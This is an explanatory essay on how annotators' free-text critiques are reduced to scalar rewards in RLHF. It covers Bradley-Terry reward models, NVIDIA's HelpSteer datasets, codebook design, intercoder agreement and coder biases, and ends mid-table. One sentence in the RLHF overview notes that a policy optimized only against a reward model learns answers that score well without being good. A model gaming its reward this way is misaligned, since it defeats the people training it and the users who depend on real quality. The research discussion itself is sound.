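# What gets lost when open-ended human feedback is coded into reward

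## From a written comment to a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of what it writes. Developers use it for qualities that no program can easily check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a story engaging. The people who judge the output, called annotators, often have more to say about an answer than the training can use. In a free-text comment, or critique, an annotator might say that an answer is well put but contains one dangerous mistake, or that it would suit a beginner but annoy an expert. Most training methods require a number, called the reward, so somebody must first sort the critique into categories, score it, average it with others or drop it.

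Take an invented example. A model has answered a question about a medicine, and an annotator writes:

> "The answer is clear and short, but the dose in sentence three is wrong. It should be 5 mg, and the error could hurt someone. For a doctor, I'd also want the source."

The comment contains seven pieces of information in 29 words. The annotator praises the answer twice, for clarity and for brevity, then reports an error (the dose), its location (sentence three), the correction (5 mg) and its severity (someone could get hurt). In the last sentence, the annotator asks for a source on behalf of doctors, but not patients. Some of the meaning lies in how these parts connect. "This could hurt someone" refers to the dose, not the missing source, and the "but" suggests that the praise does not make up for the mistake. Without the original answer, nobody can tell whether the model's dose was off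 by a factor of two or a hundred.

### How RLHF uses a judgment

The standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) goes back to InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers take a model that only continues text and fine-tune it to answer questions. Next, they collect human judgments of its answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training, which has many more stages, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

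Annotators usually compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, which gives a preference label. The preferred response can be wrong. For example, if both answers about a medicine give the wrong dose, one of them is still labeled as better.

To turn comparisons into scores, most reward models rely on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose response A has the score *a* and response B the score *b*. The probability that a judge prefers A is then

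P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If responses A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to both scores changes nothing. A reward therefore has no natural zero and means little by itself. The best reward model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), trained at NVIDIA, gave scores from −33.5 to about 2.7 on a standard test set.

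The reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of a response into one number. For each pair of responses, training minimizes −log P(chosen over rejected). This loss is about 0.13 if the model already scores the chosen response two points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores it two points lower, which leads to a larger correction. The formula's only inputs are the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, so it leaves out the annotator's reasons for choosing.

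Annotators commonly record whether a response is slightly better or much better than another, but according to Lambert, the most common practice is to keep only which response they preferred. Meta included the strength of the preference in the loss for its Llama 2 models, then removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns. The NVIDIA team got better results by multiplying the loss by the strength, from 1 to 3. Its reward model scored 92.7 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better response, compared with 91.5 for the version without strengths.

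In the last step the policy is trying to maximize, on average,

reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is measured with KL divergence, a statistic that compares the probabilities the two models give to the same text, and β is a constant that developers set. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want. A policy trained only to maximize the reward model's scores tends to produce answers that score well but are not good.

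### Why a single number

The reward has to be a scalar, meaning a single number, because of the update rule. In the family of algorithms that made RLHF popular, each change to the policy takes the direction in which to shift the model's parameters to make a given response more likely and multiplies it by a number for how good that response was. A positive number moves the parameters in that direction, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and the size of the number determines how far they move. A comment such as "The dose in sentence three is wrong" cannot serve as that number. Neither can a list of scores for clarity, accuracy and so on, until someone decides how to weigh them against each other. The reward normally covers the whole response, so the faulty third sentence and the sound ones around it share the same number.

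*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of numerical rewards to the "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. The hypothesis holds that any goal can be understood as maximizing the expected total of a numerical signal. When Sutton stated it two decades ago, learning algorithms could not have used anything else. Luo and colleagues think this has changed because language models can read, and they propose one of several methods that keep the text. To show what a single number loses, they give two comments, one calling a response redundant but correct and the other calling it compact but full of typos. Both might be scored 0.8. That score is made up, but the problem is real, and it is worse for comments such as "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", for which any number would be arbitrary.

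Scalars are still the most common format. In *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward methods, Wu (2025) attributes this to their simplicity and their fit with reinforcement learning. Wu notes that critiques are more expressive but may need additional processing before an algorithm can use them. Coding is one long-established form of such processing.

### Coding, and who does it

Social scientists code interviews and open survey answers by assigning categories, called codes, to passages of text so that they can count and compare what people said. A codebook lists the codes with definitions, examples and rules for applying them, and a coder reads the text and assigns the codes. When coders work with critiques, the passage that gets a code (the coding unit) may be a whole comment, a sentence or a single point.

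People who label data for machine learning do something similar under other names. *From Noise to Nuance* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 101 papers on labeling subjective material with the methods of qualitative research, and matched "label" to "code" and "annotation schema" to "codebook". The practices differ more than the terms. Qualitative researchers usually do the coding themselves, revise the codes as they read, and stop when new material no longer yields new codes. In a typical labeling project, researchers fix the labels beforehand, pay other people to apply them, and stop when the dataset is big enough. Qualitative researchers discuss disagreements between coders, whereas labeling projects have mostly treated them as noise. Coding critiques for training falls awkwardly between the two. Critiques are opinions, much like the material in an interview, but their volume and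 the need to turn them into a number favor fixed labels.

Critiques also add a second reader, the coder, who may be a person or another language model. The annotator reads the model's answer and says what is wrong with it, and the coder reads that critique. The coder doesn't need to know pharmacology to code the dosage critique, only to recognize that the annotator is alleging a factual error. A coder who looks up the medicine, decides that 5 mg is wrong and withholds the code is doing the annotator's job.

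The critique can be reduced to a thumbs-down, a 2 out of 5, or the signed codes "presentation +1, factual error −1, missing source −1".

| In the critique | Thumbs-down | 2 out of 5 | Three signed codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | lost | lost | merged into "presentation +1" |
| Short | lost | lost | merged into "presentation +1" |
| The dose is wrong | lost | lost | "factual error −1" |
| In sentence three | lost | lost | lost |
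| It should be 5 mg | lost | lost | lost |
| It could hurt someone | lost | perhaps part of the low score | lost |
| A doctor would want the source | lost | lost | "missing source −1", for every reader |

The score may even be misleading, because a 2 on Lambert's sample five-point scale means "partially correct but confusing or incomplete", and this annotator called the answer clear. The codes keep the most of the comment, but they distort it in other ways. They record something the annotator wanted for doctors as a general fault, and they give it exactly the same weight as an error that could injure a patient.

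### Where the text goes

A reward can ignore an annotator's reasons for different causes, and it matters which. Many systems ask only for a score. A chat application with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, for example, doesn't collect the user's reasons, so they can't be recovered later.

Other projects ask for a score and a written reason, then train on the score. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), also from NVIDIA, collected more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 annotators. Three to five people judged each pair of responses on a scale from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better", and justified their choice in 10 to 50 words. The dosage critique would have fitted within that limit. The team trained its conventional reward models on the direction and strength of the preference, and did not use the justifications in the loss.

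The NVIDIA researchers had already tried using written justifications in the earlier HelpSteer2 work, where they trained a model to write out the human justification before naming the better response. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while the same kind of model trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0. They warned against reading much into this, since they had only about 6,600 tasks and the annotators had written in whatever form they liked. Their caution seems justified. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used human critiques from the HelpSteer3 data to score the critiques that a reward model writes itself. The score was F1, which combines the share of the human's main arguments that the model found with the share of the model's arguments that the human also made. Both small models in the comparison did better when trained on this score and the verdict than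 on the verdict alone. Unlike a thumbs-down, a written reason left unused in a dataset can still turn out to be useful later.

That last experiment converts the text itself into a number, which is different from storing the text beside one. The conversion may use codes, like the three signed codes above, or produce a score directly. It often begins by splitting the text into pieces. *EnGRICH* (2026) has a language model split machine-written critiques into single evaluative claims, each supported by a verbatim quotation. The instructions require the model to preserve whether each claim is positive or negative, how specific it is and any qualification, and forbid it from guessing reasons from the final verdict. Under rules like these, "for a doctor" should stay with the request for a source. When the text is the input, the conversion rules determine what reaches the reward, and people can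 examine and change those rules.

### Two kinds of agreement

Publishers of feedback data often report an agreement figure, which can refer to either of two comparisons. One is annotator agreement, which compares people who judged the same response. In the HelpSteer2 data it was initially 0.489 on a weighted kappa scale, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers then kept the three closest annotations for each task and discarded tasks where those three still differed by more than two steps. This raised agreement to 0.843, and dropping near-ties raised it to 0.878. HelpSteer3-Preference went through much the same filter and reached 0.890. The three higher figures measure agreement only among the judgments that were kept, so they are little guide to how much the original annotators agreed.

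They also do not cover reasons. Wan and colleagues imagine three annotators who must say which of two answers about card skimming, a form of credit card theft, is more harmful. A social worker chooses A because it dwells on irresponsible behavior, and a lawyer chooses A because it is too explicit about something illegal. A journalist chooses B because it lacks detail and carries no warning. The dataset records two votes for A and one for B, without the reasons.

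Intercoder agreement is the extent to which people, or models, give the same codes to the same critique. It can be high even when annotator agreement is low. If a second annotator writes "Good answer, and the dose is right", two coders will easily see that one critique alleges an error and the other denies it, although the annotators contradict each other. Intercoder agreement can also be low when the annotators agree, for example if both annotators give the answer a 2 but the coders disagree about whether to code "this could hurt someone" as factual error or as safety.

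The remedies also differ, because a better codebook can help coders read a comment the same way but can't settle what the right dose is. Wan and colleagues cite a study in which people labeling tweets as ironic or not agreed with a kappa of only 0.37. The researchers then sharpened the definition and added an "ambiguous" label, and two experts who labeled the full set reached 0.92. Some of that gain may have come from the change of labelers.

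The route from comment to reward starts when an annotator reads a response and writes a critique. Somebody draws up a codebook and chooses the coding unit. Coders apply the codes, bringing their own biases, and a statistic measures how far they agree. A formula combines the codes, often across several annotators, into one number. A reward model learns to predict that number for new responses, and the policy trains on the predictions. Each step uses only the output of the step before it, so if the codebook doesn't record which sentence a critique refers to, the policy will not learn from these codes which sentence was wrong. Developers can compare the result with the original critique at any step, or train directly on the critique's text instead.

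## How a codebook sorts comments, and what it leaves out

Most of the work in writing a codebook goes into the rules for applying its categories. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a codebook that two education researchers wrote to classify what math tutors say to their students. It has 29 codes, and each entry has room for an explanation, clear examples, similar cases that don't qualify, borderline cases that do, and cases well outside the category. In a codebook for critiques, an entry on "factual error" might cover only comments alleging that something is false, such as "the dose is wrong". It would exclude "I'd also want the source", because a missing source is an omission, not a falsehood.

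Before writing entries like this, the designers have to decide how much text each code covers, where the categories come from, and what a coder records besides the category's name. If they leave something out at this stage, even a careful coder can't record it.

### How much text gets a code

If the coding unit is the whole critique, the coder can see that "could hurt someone" in the dosage critique is about the dose. But the codes apply to the critique as a whole, so nobody can later tell which words led to which code.

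A program can easily split feedback into sentences, but the number of sentences is a poor guide to how many points a person makes. The critique's opening sentence contains two compliments, an error and the error's location. The next is "It should be 5 mg, and the error could hurt someone", and a coder who sees only that sentence can't tell what "it" refers to.

Splitting a comment by point gives each remark its own code, but a coder has to judge where each remark ends. "The error could hurt someone" might be a separate complaint or a detail of the complaint about the dose. Depending on that judgment, the coder counts two faults or one, which can change a reward calculated from the codes. The word "but" gets no code because it falls between two remarks.

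The smaller the unit, the more a coder depends on context. In *Toward Scalable Assessment of Undergraduate Reflective Practice*, Webb, McColley and colleagues (2026) had two people code students' written reflections on science and engineering courses. One student mentioned "Leah eating the bad shrimp". The coders knew that Leah was an orange used as the patient in a class exercise. A language model given only the excerpt lacks this information, and Webb and colleagues warn that its coding could suffer. For critiques, the missing context is usually the answer the annotator was judging, such as the wording of its third sentence.

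Coders who can see the context may start coding it instead of the comment. In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) used language models to code people's reasons for wanting or not wanting to buy three sunscreens. Their rule let the models consult the product description to work out what a comment meant, but not assign a code merely because the description mentioned a feature. The same rule suits critiques. If a critique mentions sentence three, a coder can look it up but shouldn't add a fault that the annotator never raised.

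### Where the categories come from

Researchers who code deductively apply a scheme they chose beforehand, while those who code inductively derive their codes from the text. *A Computational Method for Measuring “Open Codes” in Qualitative Analysis* (Chen, Lotsos and colleagues, 2024) uses this distinction to explain why the two methods need different tests. A company that turned its quality guidelines into codes for critiques would be working deductively, and would have no code for a complaint the guidelines didn't cover.

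*Wiki surveys*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes a 1979 experiment on how a fixed list of options affects people's answers. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people what they would most prefer in a job. One version of the question offered five options: high income, no danger of being fired, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. The other version let people answer in their own words, and nearly 60% of those answers matched none of the five options, which a researcher could not have learned from the list version alone.

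Lists don't always do this much damage. *Response Options and the Measurement of Political Knowledge* reports a preregistered experiment with a representative national sample. People tend to look better informed about politics when they can choose from listed answers. In the experiment, this came mainly from the number and difficulty of the options, and less from any basic difference between open and closed questions. Unlike many critiques, political knowledge questions have right answers, so the result may not carry over completely. But it suggests that codebook designers should worry about which codes are on the list at least as much as about using a list.

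Cost explains much of the preference for lists. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, found in an experiment that open comments on balance reflect what matters to respondents. In Geer's account, closed questions took over because open answers were harder and more expensive to code, not because open answers measured opinion badly. Neuert, Meitinger and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of Open-ended Questions in Surveys*, also attribute the preference to the burden of analysis, and to the extra effort open questions demand of respondents. Language models have since made coding much cheaper, so cost is now a weaker reason to prefer lists.

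A codebook for critiques has one advantage over a closed survey question. The coder applies it after the annotator has written the comment, so a missing category distorts the record of the comment but not the comment itself. This advantage disappears if a project gives annotators a list of faults before they write.

Inductive coding can capture complaints that nobody foresaw, but its quality is harder to judge. Agreement statistics treat differences between coders as error, but inductive coders are supposed to notice different things. Chen and colleagues therefore pool the codes of several coders, merge those with similar names and definitions, and compare each coder with the pool. Coverage is the share of the pool that a coder found, with more weight on codes that several coders found. Overlap measures how closely the coder's codes match everyone else's, and novelty measures how many of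 them nobody else had. Divergence measures how much the coder's emphasis differs from the others'.

They tested this on 127 messages from an online community for physics-teaching software, with four human coders and four machine coders. A model instructed to produce far too many codes reached 78.7% coverage. A model that had coded an unrelated, made-up conversation reached only 35.6%, and its divergence was 75.7%, compared with 64.9% for the same model working normally. The measures therefore expose irrelevant codes well, but a coder can also get high coverage simply by producing a great many codes. The pool also contains only what at least one coder noticed, and tuning can't change that. If no coder recorded severity, a codebook without it could still have excellent coverage.

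Merging labels can also lose detail. At one step, the method keeps the shorter of two similar labels. If it treated "missing source for doctors" and "missing source" as similar enough to merge, the remaining label would no longer mention doctors.

Many projects combine the two approaches, and critiques probably need both. Pandey and Jajoo collected all the written reasons and listed the recurring supports and objections, without looking at how keen each person was to buy. They merged different wordings of the same idea before fixing the list. The list has to be fixed at some point if the codes are to feed a formula, because the formula needs the same inputs for every critique.

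### What a code records

If each unit can have only one code, the coder has to choose which of the annotator's concerns matters most. This does little harm when the units are small. In the tutoring project, the experts gave more than one label to 6.1% of the test utterances, and He and colleagues used only the first recorded label when they scored the models. More is lost when the unit is a whole critique. If the dosage critique could have only one code, a coder would presumably pick "factual error", and the request for a source would not be recorded.

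Codes also need a direction, because "clarity" could mean that an answer was clear or that it wasn't. Pandey and Jajoo had 94 women in India rate three sunscreen concepts and explain each rating in writing. For each explanation, they scored seven reasons, such as price or trust in the product's claims, as +1 if the reason counted in favor of buying, −1 if it counted against, and 0 if the woman hadn't used it. A statistical model predicted how likely each woman was to buy, on a scale from 1 to 5, from her background, the product's features, and her ratings of how believable and how distinctive it was. Its average error was 0.717 points, which fell to 0.564 when the signed codes were added.

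The comments therefore contained useful information that the other ratings did not. It is harder to say how much, because the women wrote their reasons after giving the purchase rating, and people tend to write reasons that fit the number they have just chosen. Pandey and Jajoo guarded against the most obvious form of this by leaving out codes that restate the outcome, such as an explicit intention to buy. When they put those codes back as a check, the error dropped further, to 0.535.

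Counting errors without considering their severity can rank a worse answer above a better one. In the guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference, an NVIDIA dataset, Wang and colleagues told annotators to consider the overall impact of an answer's mistakes rather than their number. Their example is a question about who won the Euro 2024 soccer tournament. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while another gets the date and city right but names England. The first response is better, but a codebook that records "factual error" without severity would favor the second because it has one error instead of two.

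Grading severity takes more judgment than sorting by topic, though, especially when the annotator doesn't spell out the danger. Webb and colleagues had similar trouble grading depth of thought. They coded what each student wrote about, such as a class activity or a teammate, and how deeply the student had thought about it, on four levels. Keywords and contrasting phrases were not enough to settle disagreements about depth, so they had to add full excerpts to the codebook, each with a justification for its code. A severity scale would probably need similar excerpts and justifications.

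The quotations in *EnGRICH* show which part of the critique a claim comes from, but not necessarily which passage of the answer is at fault. A training method that rewards or penalizes individual sentences needs that passage identified, so the codebook should have a separate field for it.

A comment may include conditions that limit it to certain readers or situations. If the codebook has no place to record them, a doctor's request for a source becomes a general complaint, and a policy trained on enough codes like that may learn to add references that most patients don't need.

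Finally, a codebook needs a place for comments that fit none of its codes. He and colleagues label an utterance "None" if it matches none of their 29 codes. For critiques, it helps to reserve "none" for comments with nothing to code, such as "ok", and add a separate "other" for real complaints without a category. Otherwise, an unforeseen complaint looks the same as no complaint. Blank results are also worth checking. When Pandey and Jajoo's smaller model found no reasons in a comment, they sent it to a larger model for a second reading.

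### One critique, three codebooks

The three invented codebooks below differ only in how much they let the coder record.

| Codebook | Coding of the dosage critique | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Coarse:** one code for the whole critique (correctness, presentation or other) | correctness | Whether this is praise or complaint; both compliments; the location, correction and danger; the source; the doctor |
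| **Medium:** one signed code per point | clarity +1, brevity +1, factual error −1, possible harm −1, missing source −1 | The location; the correction; the link between the harm and the dose; the doctor |
| **Fine:** for each point, a signed code, a severity grade, a sentence number and an audience | clarity +1; brevity +1; factual error −1, dangerous, sentence 3; missing source −1, minor, doctors | The figure of 5 mg; the "but" that weighs the praise against the error |

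The medium codebook records the danger as a separate fault. A formula that adds up the codes would therefore count the wrong dose twice, and it would give the same total if the missing source were the dangerous fault instead. The fine codebook solves this by attaching the danger to the error. It still can't record the correction itself, because that would require a code for every possible dose. A coder can note that the annotator offered a correction, but preserving the corrected dose of 5 mg requires keeping the comment's text.

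Each detail a codebook records multiplies the number of possible combinations. Twenty codes, two directions, three grades of severity and three audiences make 360, even before location is added. Most would be too rare to test. The later version of Webb and colleagues' codebook had six topics and four levels, which make 24 combinations, and they tried it on 44 reflections. For at least two of the combinations they report 100% agreement but no kappa, presumably because neither coder ever used them.

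The designers can reduce the problem by recording severity, location and audience in separate fields and testing each field on its own. Location and audience are easy to add, because it is usually clear whether an annotator has stated them. Severity takes more work to code, but without it a typo and a dangerous dose can get the same code.

### What NVIDIA asked annotators to record

Wang and colleagues publish the full guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference, so we can see which of these choices a large project made. The annotators did much of the coding themselves. They rated each response from 1 to 5 for correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. They also had five boxes to tick under correctness, including "Contains incorrect information" and "Key information is missing", and seven under coherence, for faults such as repetition, contradiction and awkward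 phrasing.

An annotator with the dosage complaint could tick the box for incorrect information and give low marks for correctness and high marks for coherence. There is no box for danger and no "other" box, and none of the boxes lets the annotator identify the faulty sentence. All twelve boxes are for problems, so praise can appear only in the ratings. The overall rating was supposed to cover anything the other ratings missed, so an unusual complaint could lower the score without a label to explain why.

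The annotators would probably never have seen the question about the medicine. The guidelines told them to flag and skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. So researchers who built an inductive codebook from the comments in this dataset would find few complaints about dangerous medical errors, and might conclude that they didn't need a code for them.

Annotators also had limited freedom in writing their reasons, which had to be 10 to 50 words long and avoid lists, vague statements and the first person. An annotator who wrote "I'd also want the source" would have had to reword it, perhaps as "The response lacks a source", which presents one person's wish as a defect of the answer.

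The text also had to begin by saying that one response was "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, in the same terms as the preference label. This formula takes up seven or eight words, so an annotator who wrote the minimum of ten had two or three left for the reason. Annotators wrote a longer explanation of 50 to 250 words for each response's helpfulness rating, but it had to start by restating that rating, for example with "The response is partially helpful."

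Wang and colleagues scripted the openings to make the format uniform. The openings are harmless for a reader, but they can mislead anyone testing how much information the comments contain, because a model could predict the preference almost perfectly from the opening words and learn nothing from the rest. The remedy is to remove whatever repeats the outcome before measuring what the reasons add, as Pandey and Jajoo did with their codes.

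### Counting reasons by keyword

To find out why annotators preferred one response to another, Wang and colleagues counted keywords in the short justifications. They had a word list for each of the five rated qualities, drawn from the 500 most frequent words, and counted a justification toward a quality if it contained at least one word from that quality's list. They compared the results with those from HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset whose guidelines didn't limit justifications to one or two sentences.

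| Quality | Some of the keywords | HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | accurate, wrong, missing, information | 49.4% | 67.7% |
| Coherence | clear, confusing, relevant, format | 49.5% | 66.5% |
| Verbosity | short, concise, detailed, comprehensive | 31.2% | 46.5% |
| Helpfulness | helpful, useful, instruction | 16.5% | 39.2% |
| Complexity | simple, easy, depth | 9.2% | 17.1% |
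| Average length | | 215 characters | 483 characters |

This is a very simple deductive codebook applied by a program. It does quite well on the dosage critique, counting "clear" toward coherence, "short" toward verbosity and "wrong" toward correctness. It misses the harm and the source because neither "hurt" nor "source" is on any list.

Wang and colleagues call the method high-precision and low-recall, meaning that its matches are mostly right but it misses a lot. The low recall is surely real, since a comment like "The dose is ten times too high" is a complaint about correctness but contains no keyword. The high precision is less certain, because they infer it from how they chose the words. "Easy to understand" would count toward complexity because of "easy" and toward correctness because of "understand", but not toward coherence, where it arguably belongs. The totals also mix praise with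 complaints. For example, "accurate" and "inaccurate" both count toward the 49.4% for correctness.

The verbosity figure is also hard to interpret. Under the guidelines, length should rarely affect an annotator's preference directly, except to break a tie. Yet nearly a third of the justifications contain a word from the verbosity list. Some annotators may have ignored the instruction, but the list includes "detailed", "comprehensive" and "thorough", which people often use to praise an answer for being complete, and the guidelines group completeness with correctness.

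Comparing HelpSteer3 with HelpSteer2 gives a rough idea of how much a word limit leaves out. The percentages add up to an average of about 2.4 of the five qualities per justification in HelpSteer2 and about 1.6 in HelpSteer3. Mentions of correctness and coherence fell by about a quarter and mentions of complexity by nearly half, as one would expect if people with little space give their main reason and drop the others. The two datasets also differ in their prompts, annotators and responses, so the drop can't all be attributed to the word limit, although Wang and colleagues do attribute it to length. Within HelpSteer3, too, the multilingual justifications were the shortest, at 144 characters, and mentioned each quality least often.

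Instructions also seem to influence what people mention. NVIDIA told annotators of programming tasks to check whether the code had enough explanatory comments, and 38.0% of their justifications contained a verbosity word, compared with 31.3% for general tasks. Wang and colleagues think the instruction is the likely reason. If so, the frequency of a complaint isn't a reliable measure of how much people care about it, because the guidelines may have prompted it.

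### Revising the codebook

First drafts of codebooks rarely work well. Hruschka and colleagues (2004), in *Reliability in Coding Open-Ended Data*, found that teams coding interviews from HIV research began with very different results. After they revised the codebook and recoded the material, often more than once, most codes reached a kappa of about 0.8.

This kind of revision takes a lot of expert time, most of it spent on easy cases. He and colleagues tried to find the hard ones automatically. They took the January 2026 draft of the tutoring codebook and had six language models from different companies apply it to 6,595 utterances. For each utterance they calculated

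disagreement = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

where p is the share of models that chose a given label, n is the number of models, and the sum runs over all the labels chosen. If all six models agree, the result is 0. It is about 0.25 if one model dissents, 0.39 if they split three against three, and 1 if each picks a different label.

The two experts who had written the codebook then helped revise it in three ways. In the first, a language model proposed changes based on the disputed cases, and the experts accepted, rejected or edited them. In the second, the experts answered questions about the boundaries between labels, and a language model used their answers to rewrite the entries. In the third, the experts labeled disputed utterances without seeing the models' choices and wrote down their reasons, and a language model used the labels and reasons to rewrite the entries. To compare the codebooks,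 the researchers had the six models apply each one to 4,032 other utterances and checked the results against labels the experts had agreed on.

| Codebook | Accuracy | Time per expert for the revision |
|---|---|---|
| January draft | 53.4% | none |
| Model's changes, without experts | 53.1% | none |
| Model's changes, edited by experts (better version) | 53.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Experts' answers to questions (best version) | 60.5% | 3.0 hours |
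| Experts' labels and written reasons | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Experts' own revision over six months | 57.8% | about 300 hours on the whole project |

Editing the model's proposals barely helped. The model had information about where the disagreements were but not which side the experts would take, so its proposed changes were guesses. Labels with written reasons worked best, outperforming the codebook that the experts had revised by hand.

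The time saving is less impressive than it looks. The experts did the three-hour exercises after finishing their six months of work, so they already knew the material well. They also did the labeling exercise last, which may have improved its results. And the test measured how well language models, not people, could apply the codebook. The method also finds only cases on which the models disagree. If all six misread an utterance in the same way, its score is 0 and experts may never see it.

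### Does agreement come at the expense of hard distinctions?

The easiest way to increase agreement between coders is to remove the distinctions they find difficult. Suppose two coders read 100 critiques. They agree on "factual error" for 40, "safety" for 20 and "other" for 10. For the remaining 30, one chooses "factual error" and the other chooses "safety", so they agree 70% of the time. If the designers merge those two codes into "serious problem", agreement rises to 100%, although the coders understand the critiques no better than before. Dangerous and harmless mistakes then get the same code, so the reward can no longer differ between them.

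Disagreement can also lead to a finer codebook. Webb and colleagues noticed that their coders kept disagreeing about whether a passage described a personal experience or a connection with other people. Many of the disputed passages used "we", as when a student wrote about a lab group struggling to choose a research question, and these fitted neither code properly. The researchers added a third code, "Group Experience", rather than merging the two, and tightened the definitions of the others. For the most basic level of the code about other people, kappa rose from 0.224 to 0.550. The second round used a new, smaller set of reflections, so the new code may not explain the whole increase, but the researchers achieved it without giving up a distinction.

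The tutoring study supports the same conclusion. He and colleagues sorted the labels into three groups of ten by how much the models had disagreed about them. They measured accuracy within each group using F1, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms. With the codebook based on the experts' labels and reasons, F1 rose from 0.295 to 0.568 for the most disputed group and from 0.660 to 0.727 for the least disputed. The most disputed group improved the most, though it was still the least accurate.

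Neither study shows that the worry is unfounded. The set of labels in the tutoring project stayed largely fixed, so the experiment provides little evidence about teams that can merge or delete codes, or that must reach a certain kappa before training. A code's meaning can also narrow while its name stays the same. If the revised rule for "safety" requires the annotator to use a word like "dangerous" or "hurt", coders will agree more but miss every critique that describes a danger in other words.

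He and colleagues were protected against this in the tutoring study because they compared the models with the experts' labels, and not only with one another, so a rule that was easy to apply but too narrow would have lowered the score. A team coding critiques can do something similar by having experts code a sample in full detail before any revision, and setting those labels aside for comparison. If the experts applied "safety" to 20 critiques in the sample and coders using the new codebook find only eight of them, the coders may agree perfectly about those eight while missing the other 12.

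## Biases of human and machine coders

Many of the careless mistakes coders make cancel out over thousands of critiques. If a coder sometimes enters "brevity" instead of "clarity", the reward becomes noisier but doesn't favor any kind of answer. Mistakes that follow a pattern do more damage. Suppose coders overlook a third of the complaints about missing sources when a critique opens with praise, and none when it doesn't. Well-written answers get more praise, so they are penalized less for leaving out sources. A reward model trained on these codes would score well-written answers without sources too highly, and collecting more critiques wouldn't fix this.

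### Coders' habits and long comments

Survey researchers face this problem when coders match job descriptions to a standard list of occupations. In *Measuring and Detecting Errors in Occupational Coding*, Belloni, Brugiavini and colleagues used a specialized program to recode the Dutch answers in a large European survey of older people. The program's codes differed from the survey's own for 28% of last jobs and 30% of current jobs, even when comparing only the broadest occupational groups. Belloni and colleagues treat the program as the benchmark, though it presumably made some of the mistakes.

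*Classifying Open-Ended Reports* (Conrad, Couper and Sakshaug, 2016) compared pairs of codes from the Current Population Survey, a US employment survey, and found that coders agreed less about longer occupation descriptions. In a follow-up experiment, extra length reduced agreement for occupations that were easy to classify and slightly increased it for difficult ones. When asked to explain their decisions aloud, coders described using informal rules based on superficial features of the description. Coders who share such a rule will agree with each other even if the rule is wrong.

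A critique can usually have several codes, so extra detail may cause less trouble than it does in a job description, but coders' informal rules are still a risk. If two coders both assume that a comment opening with praise is positive, they will code the dosage critique the same way and both miss the dangerous dose. Rules like this do most harm to long, carefully qualified comments, so the reward would lean toward the opinions of people who write short, blunt ones.

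Individual habits also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. Suppose each coder handles *m* critiques, and a share *ρ* of the variation in the codes comes from who did the coding. The variance of an estimate, such as how common a complaint is, then grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If *ρ* is only 0.01 and each coder handles 1,000 critiques, the factor is about 11, so 50,000 critiques coded by 50 people give an estimate about as precise as 4,550 critiques with independent coding errors. Hiring more coders to handle smaller batches lowers the factor. Distributing the critiques at random also helps, because if one strict coder handles all the critiques of one model's answers, the coder's strictness will look like a fault in the model.

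### The halo effect

A coder's overall impression of a comment can influence every code, a bias called the halo effect, which Edward Thorndike documented in human ratings in 1920. A coder alarmed by "the error could hurt someone" might also grade the missing source as serious, or skip the compliment about clarity. The codes become correlated, so a reward that adds them up exaggerates the gap between answers people liked and answers they didn't. Giving accuracy more weight won't help much, because its code partly reflects the rest of the comment.

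The halo effect is hard to measure because good qualities do occur together; essays with clear arguments, for example, also tend to have better grammar. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), researchers had 12 language models score essays on several traits, and the scores for different traits had correlations of 0.48 to 0.79. After a statistical model accounted for real differences between the essays, the remaining correlation averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Among trained human raters, it was almost zero in one group and about 0.26 in another. These figures don't settle whether people or models are worse, because the comparison reversed when both scored the same traits on the same essays.

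The usual remedy is to make a separate pass for each code, so that the coder considers only one question at a time. For this reason, the language-model judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) mainly assess one criterion per request. With 29 codes, the coder has to read every critique 29 times.

An experiment with human coders shows that separate passes change the results, but not that the results become more accurate. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to one of five layouts for labeling hate speech and offensive language in 3,000 tweets.

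| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

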